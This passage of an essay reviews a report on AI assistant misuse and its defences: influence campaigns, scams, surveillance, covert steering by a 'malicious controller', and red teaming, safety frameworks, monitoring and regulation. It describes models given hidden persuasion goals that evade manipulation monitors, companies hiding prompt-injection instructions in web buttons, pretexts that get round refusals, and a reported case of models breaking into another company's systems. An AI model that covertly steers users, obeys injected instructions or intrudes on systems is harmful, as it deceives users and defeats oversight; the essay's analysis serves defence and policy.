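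OpenAI also looked at which efforts reached people. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories the operators placed in established news outlets appeared to reach a wider audience than posts from fake social media accounts. This suggests that easily produced content isn't enough to make propaganda effective, since an editor's decision to run a story mattered more than the number of posts. In August, OpenAI had banned accounts behind another pro-Russian operation, whose think tank used real researchers' names, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. OpenAI judged that this operation, though elaborate, had reached relatively small audiences.

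OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes the closest match to Chapter 16's automated grassroots campaign. People using accounts of Chinese origin invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and joined arguments over data centres in the United States. They asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several social networks, but they still directed the work themselves and wrote reports on it for their superiors.

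On this evidence, AI has made influence operations cheaper but not noticeably more successful. The evidence is incomplete, though, because OpenAI and Google see only what happens on their own services, and an operator can avoid both by using an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. Those conversations would leave investigators much less to find than a fake think tank does.

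### Fraud and non-consensual images

Rodriguez and colleagues expected assistants to build fraudulent websites and apps that collect card numbers and passwords or install malware. They paid less attention to frauds that depend on long correspondence, where an assistant's memory and ability to keep replying are most useful. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a Cambodia-based romance scam that targeted young men in Indonesia through a fake dating agency. The operators wrote some prompts by hand and used automated chatbots to keep other conversations going. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers.

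People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, a third more than in 2023. That figure covers internet crime of every kind, and nobody knows how much of it AI accounts for.

Non-consensual images include photos altered with AI to remove a person's clothes. Image generators can make these without an assistant. Rodriguez's group worried that an assistant could also help with tasks such as finding victims, sending the images to people they know and writing blackmail messages. The clearest figures are about children. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Better detection and new reporting habits can inflate such counts, which also give little evidence of whether assistants did any of the targeting.

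### Surveillance and censorship

Governments can buy or steal records from phones, cars, cameras and social media, and Rodriguez and colleagues feared that assistants would make it easy to link those records to one person. A case from February 2026 partly supports their wider worry about repression. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI found that this effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. Its activities included reporting dissidents' accounts en masse and forging documents. Because the case involved harassment and censorship by a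 large staff, it is weak evidence for the automated tracking that Rodriguez and colleagues feared.

### Delegation to a malicious controller

The last threat in Chapter 8 arises because people use assistants to take over part of a decision, such as which flat to view or which policy to support, and so give up some control over it. The assistant follows whoever sets its instructions, and that may be someone other than the user. If this "actual controller" is malicious, they can steer the user's decisions to suit themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues don't say who the controller might be. It could be the developer, a company that builds a product on the developer's model, or a government with power over either.

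Such steering doesn't necessarily break the terms of service, because these mostly restrict users, and the company that wrote them may be the one doing the steering. An assistant can also steer people with true statements, by mentioning one option first or leaving out a drawback, so there may be no false statement to prosecute. Many countries require companies to disclose paid promotion, but someone who controls an assistant and has a political aim can steer people without being paid. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. A small push on a minor decision would probably not meet that threshold.

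An invented example shows why it would also be hard to notice. Suppose a million people ask an assistant to help them choose between two options, and half would normally pick each. The controller has the assistant favour one option slightly, and 52% now pick it, which means 20,000 people changed their decision. Each of them had a sensible conversation and made a choice that seemed their own, and none can see what they would have chosen otherwise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual standard of statistical significance, an auditor would need data on about 9,800 users of the biased assistant and as many users of an unbiased one. The controller has that data, but outsiders usually don't.

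Two percentage points is small compared with what experiments have found. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

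| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

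Moving the same placement from a search page to a chat made no significant difference, but telling the model to persuade made a large one. Hiding that aim reduced the model's success by about a third, but the model still steered far more people than the search engine did, and few of them noticed. Adding a label barely helped.

It is less clear that the steering did any harm. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their e-book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the same point about this result. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The stakes were also low, since a poor choice meant only ending up with the wrong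 e-book.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more serious choices with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more of an imaginary sum into a riskier fund, and compared the model with equally one-sided cards. On investments and public policy, the model generally changed more beliefs than the cards did. The health results were mixed, and one version of the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

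The researchers told some copies of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave others only the goal. On public policy, 30.3% of replies from the first group contained these tactics, compared with 8.8% from the second, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. A monitor that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss an assistant that influences people just as well without it.

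In these experiments, people still made the final choice. If they let the assistant place the order, whoever controls it no longer has to persuade them.

Ordinary businesses looking for customers have already tried to steer other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) found companies using a form of prompt injection, hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A person who clicked the button got a summary, but the hidden instructions were also meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in later conversations. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for making them were available.

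## What protections does the report propose, and how have they worked?

Rodriguez and colleagues sort their recommendations into three groups, covering how developers should build and run assistants, what security research they should fund, and what governments should do. When they wrote, almost all of these measures were voluntary. Developers have since adopted much of the advice on building and running assistants, and the European Union and California have enacted parts of the advice for governments.

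### What developers should do

The chapter first recommends red teaming, in which authorised testers act as attackers. In 2024, testers often tried individual prompts to see whether a model would break a particular rule. The chapter recommends that they instead simulate whole attacks by adversaries with different goals and abilities, targeting both the model and the systems on which its developer builds and runs it.

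Anthropic has since automated part of this work. It already paid outsiders who found jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set out to build a system that could find them at least as well as all of those outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October. The comparison tested only the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, not a whole attack.

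Rodriguez and colleagues also want developers to review each model before release, judge how much harm its misuse could do and restrict it accordingly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out such a process. Google published the first version in May 2024, a month after the ethics report, and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026).

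The framework relies on "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no safeguards. For misuse, Google sets these levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google may then release it to outside users only after an internal body has examined a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

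The three areas do not include fraud or non-consensual images, so Google has to control these through other rules, such as the Prohibited Use Policy that Google (2026) lists among its protections. Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, though the only one for misuse concerns weapons. A model that made ordinary break-ins much easier could therefore stay below every threshold.

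Google also treats a release as less risky if other public models can do the same things with weaker safeguards. That makes sense for a single release, because withholding one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google acknowledges that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind.

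*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, praises the lower levels and tighter security but criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google's governance section is one paragraph long and does not name the body that approves releases.

The chapter also recommends giving outside researchers access, which would partly answer that objection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for all three misuse areas. Its assessment of the safeguards covers cyberattacks and weapons but has no section on manipulation.

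### Restricting who can use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure their software. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google also withheld a model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

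Restricted access has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because the developer does not have to guess a stranger's intentions from a prompt. It also gives defenders time, although two months is short for organisations that are slow to install fixes. The developer chooses who gets access, and is less likely to choose a small hospital or town council than a large software company.

### Monitoring and rapid response

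"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" warns developers not to "over-index" on measures taken before release. Some risks are visible in the model, but many more depend on what people connect it to. The report therefore recommends that developers watch for attempted misuse, study the effects of successful misuse across the population, and be able to quickly switch off an assistant's actions or its links to other software.

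Google uses classifiers to detect misuse of Gemini and disables malicious accounts. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several campaigns this way and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards.

Attackers have adapted by treating accounts as disposable. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a state-linked group trying to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script reportedly also gets past CAPTCHAs and text-message checks. Another group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which can hide one user's pattern of requests from each company. GTIG suggests that AI companies look for the network traces these tools leave. Closing an account sets the attacker back and helps the company learn what to look for, but attackers can continue if they have many other accounts.

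### Responsible disclosure

The chapter recommends that developers and outside researchers share worrying test results with other developers, third parties or regulators through an agreed process. Its model is the US "vulnerabilities and equities process", which, according to the chapter, encourages companies to disclose flaws by removing their risk of liability.

That description of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is wrong. Its charter, which the White House published in 2017, sets out how federal agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret for intelligence, military or police work. The process does not shield companies from lawsuits.

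The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is much closer to what Rodriguez and colleagues describe. It protects companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats, including security vulnerabilities, if they follow the Act's rules. The protection covers only the sharing, so a company can still be held liable for selling a faulty product. It has also been unreliable, since Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The chapter's mistake does not undermine its idea that legal protection might get AI companies to report more.

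A disclosure problem of this kind arose in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the US government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

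When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker can usually issue a fix. A widely used cryptographic method has no comparable owner and can take years to replace, so it is harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw and when. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because others may make the same discoveries. The agency's request also shows why the real equities process matters here, since a government that learns of a weakness may want to use it as well as fix it.

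### Research and government action

Rodriguez and colleagues think research on AI misuse is split between fields such as cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning. In their second group of recommendations, they call on those fields to work together on shared data sets and tests. Some shared resources now exist, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which GTIG uses to classify the attacks it sees. But shared tests, like any fixed list of known attacks, can make a defence look stronger than it is.

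Under the heading of visibility, incentives and enforcement, the chapter asks governments to:

- help build a supply of independent red teams;
- acquire enough technical skill to collect and pass on intelligence about misuse;
- encourage companies to report incidents;
- plan for crises, with exercises in which officials and developers rehearse their roles.

Governments have done some of this. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, sometimes before release. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held an exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 with more than 50 experts from government and industry. But much of the public information about misuse still comes from the companies whose models attackers use.

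The chapter names no sanction for a developer that adopts none of these protections. The EU's AI Act, which came later, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

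California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) has lighter testing requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report the results of their assessments, but they choose the tests themselves. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

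Both laws target very large harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that found its assistant running an ordinary scam would rarely have to report it under either law.

General laws can also apply. The Hill (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. That case concerns a developer's loss of control over its models, and it does not establish what a developer owes the victims of a malicious user.

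### Measures against disinformation

In Chapter 16, Gabriel and colleagues propose technical and policy measures against misinformation and acknowledge weaknesses in most of them. Developers could limit what assistants do, for instance by stopping them from giving political opinions or filtering prompts and answers. The researchers consider this effective in the short term but not foolproof, because models can develop unplanned abilities.

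Detection tools worked poorly when "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" was written. The report cites an OpenAI classifier that recognised 26% of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a website received 1,000 posts, 100 of them written by AI, the classifier would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, so about three-quarters of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had already withdrawn the tool in July 2023. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated material, avoid some of these errors, but only if the model's operator adds them and nobody removes them.

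"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also suggests limiting personalisation and adding prompts that encourage users to think critically. Limiting personalisation would probably achieve little, because it had only a small effect in the later persuasion experiments. Requiring assistants to cite sources may help people check claims, but the report concedes that an advanced model could choose sources because people find them persuasive.

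The report's policy measures include a ban on using assistants for campaigning or lobbying, written into licences and terms of service. Critics of similar bans on social media argued that such bans favour incumbents, who already have money and attention, over newcomers. A company also has to establish who is responsible before it can punish anyone, which gets harder as assistants act more independently.

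Labels on AI-generated content and rules that make bots identify themselves depend on the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain. California has had a law on undisclosed bots since 2019, but the chapter notes complaints that it lacks a means of enforcement. Even an honest label may have little effect, as in the e-book experiment. The chapter also recommends public education and cites good evidence that digital literacy programmes work in some circumstances, but adds that nobody yet knew how well they would work against a personalised assistant.

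### One fraud campaign, from release to the bank

A hypothetical fraud shows how these safeguards work together. A fraudster wants to email 5,000 very small British businesses, posing as one of each business's suppliers, to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The fraudster plans to have an AI assistant research each business, write the email and answer any reply.

The release review doesn't stop this kind of fraud, because every useful assistant can write business emails and the likely losses are far below "severe scale". Red teamers may notice that the model will write fake invoices, and the developer can train it to refuse. The fraudster then tells the model that he works for a supplier and needs to notify customers of its new bank account. The only important falsehood in the email is who owns that account, which the model can't check.

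Monitoring is more likely to work, because few honest users write on behalf of hundreds of unrelated suppliers. If the developer closes each account after 250 emails, the fraudster needs 20 accounts to finish, which is only a minor obstacle for someone with a script that registers them.

After that, the defence depends on organisations that the chapter doesn't mention. Email filters block 90% of the messages, so 500 arrive. Careful owners ring the supplier on a number they already have, but 20 businesses try to pay. UK banks generally compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and they can delay a suspicious payment. If these measures stop half the payments, ten businesses lose money.

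Each safeguard removes a share of what the previous one let through, so halving the number of emails sent would cut the victims from ten to five, as would stopping half of the payments that now get past the bank. The two improvements are equally effective only while the fraudster depends on the developer's service. A fraudster who uses an open-weight model avoids much of the developer's protection.

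| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Release review | Can restrict access, and the developer can change its mind | Can prevent publication, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Training to refuse | Stops crude requests | The fraudster can train the refusals away |
| Account monitoring and closure | Finds patterns and raises costs | Does not apply |
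| Shared warnings | Can cover prompts, accounts, web domains and bank details | Can still cover domains and bank details |
| Email filters | Work | Work equally well |
| Ringing the supplier | Works | Works equally well |
| The bank's checks | Work | Work equally well |

Chapter 8 does not discuss open-weight models, and Chapter 16 mentions open-source models only as a problem for detecting AI-generated media. Google recognises that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards, but its framework permits release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

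Attackers already use both commercial and open-weight models. Markovic reports that the automated exploit system Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found in November 2026 was connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally. In February, GTIG described a criminal service that was advertised as an independent model but relied on commercial ones. Account controls therefore still apply to some criminals who appear to use independent models. How long that lasts depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones, currently some months.

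### Where should the defences be?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Their main example is phishing. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the harmful part is usually the link or attachment. They would rely on email filters and similar protections, and use red teaming mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

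Rodriguez and colleagues partly agree with them, warning against relying too much on measures taken before release. But they mostly propose more work by the developer instead, such as monitoring and emergency shutdowns. Their recommendations include no role for email providers and banks, even though a developer could hardly measure the effects of fraud across a population without information from them.

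Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about the invented fraud. Regulation can also give downstream defenders a stronger reason to act. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most individuals and very small businesses tricked into making such payments, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Chapter 8 proposes nothing that would give AI developers a comparable financial stake in preventing misuse.

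Their argument is weaker when nobody downstream can undo the harm. A bank can block a payment, but once a fake nude image of a schoolchild has circulated, deleting copies helps much less than if the model had refused to make it. Developers can also see things that individual victims can't. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, the company could see that one set of users was attacking all the targets, each of which could see only the attack on itself.

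None of these defences deals well with a malicious controller. Chapter 8 calls for more research on this threat, but none of its recommended safeguards is designed for it. If the malicious controller is the developer, it also runs the release review and the monitoring. Google's framework covers harmful manipulation, but it defines misuse as the work of "threat actors" using deployed or stolen models. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders, and the framework has no procedure for cases where the company's leadership wants the assistant to steer people.

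Outside testers could look for such steering by comparing the advice an assistant gives to many similar users, or its advice before and after a change in its instructions. They would need access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The chapter recommends independent red teams but does not propose a right of access for them.
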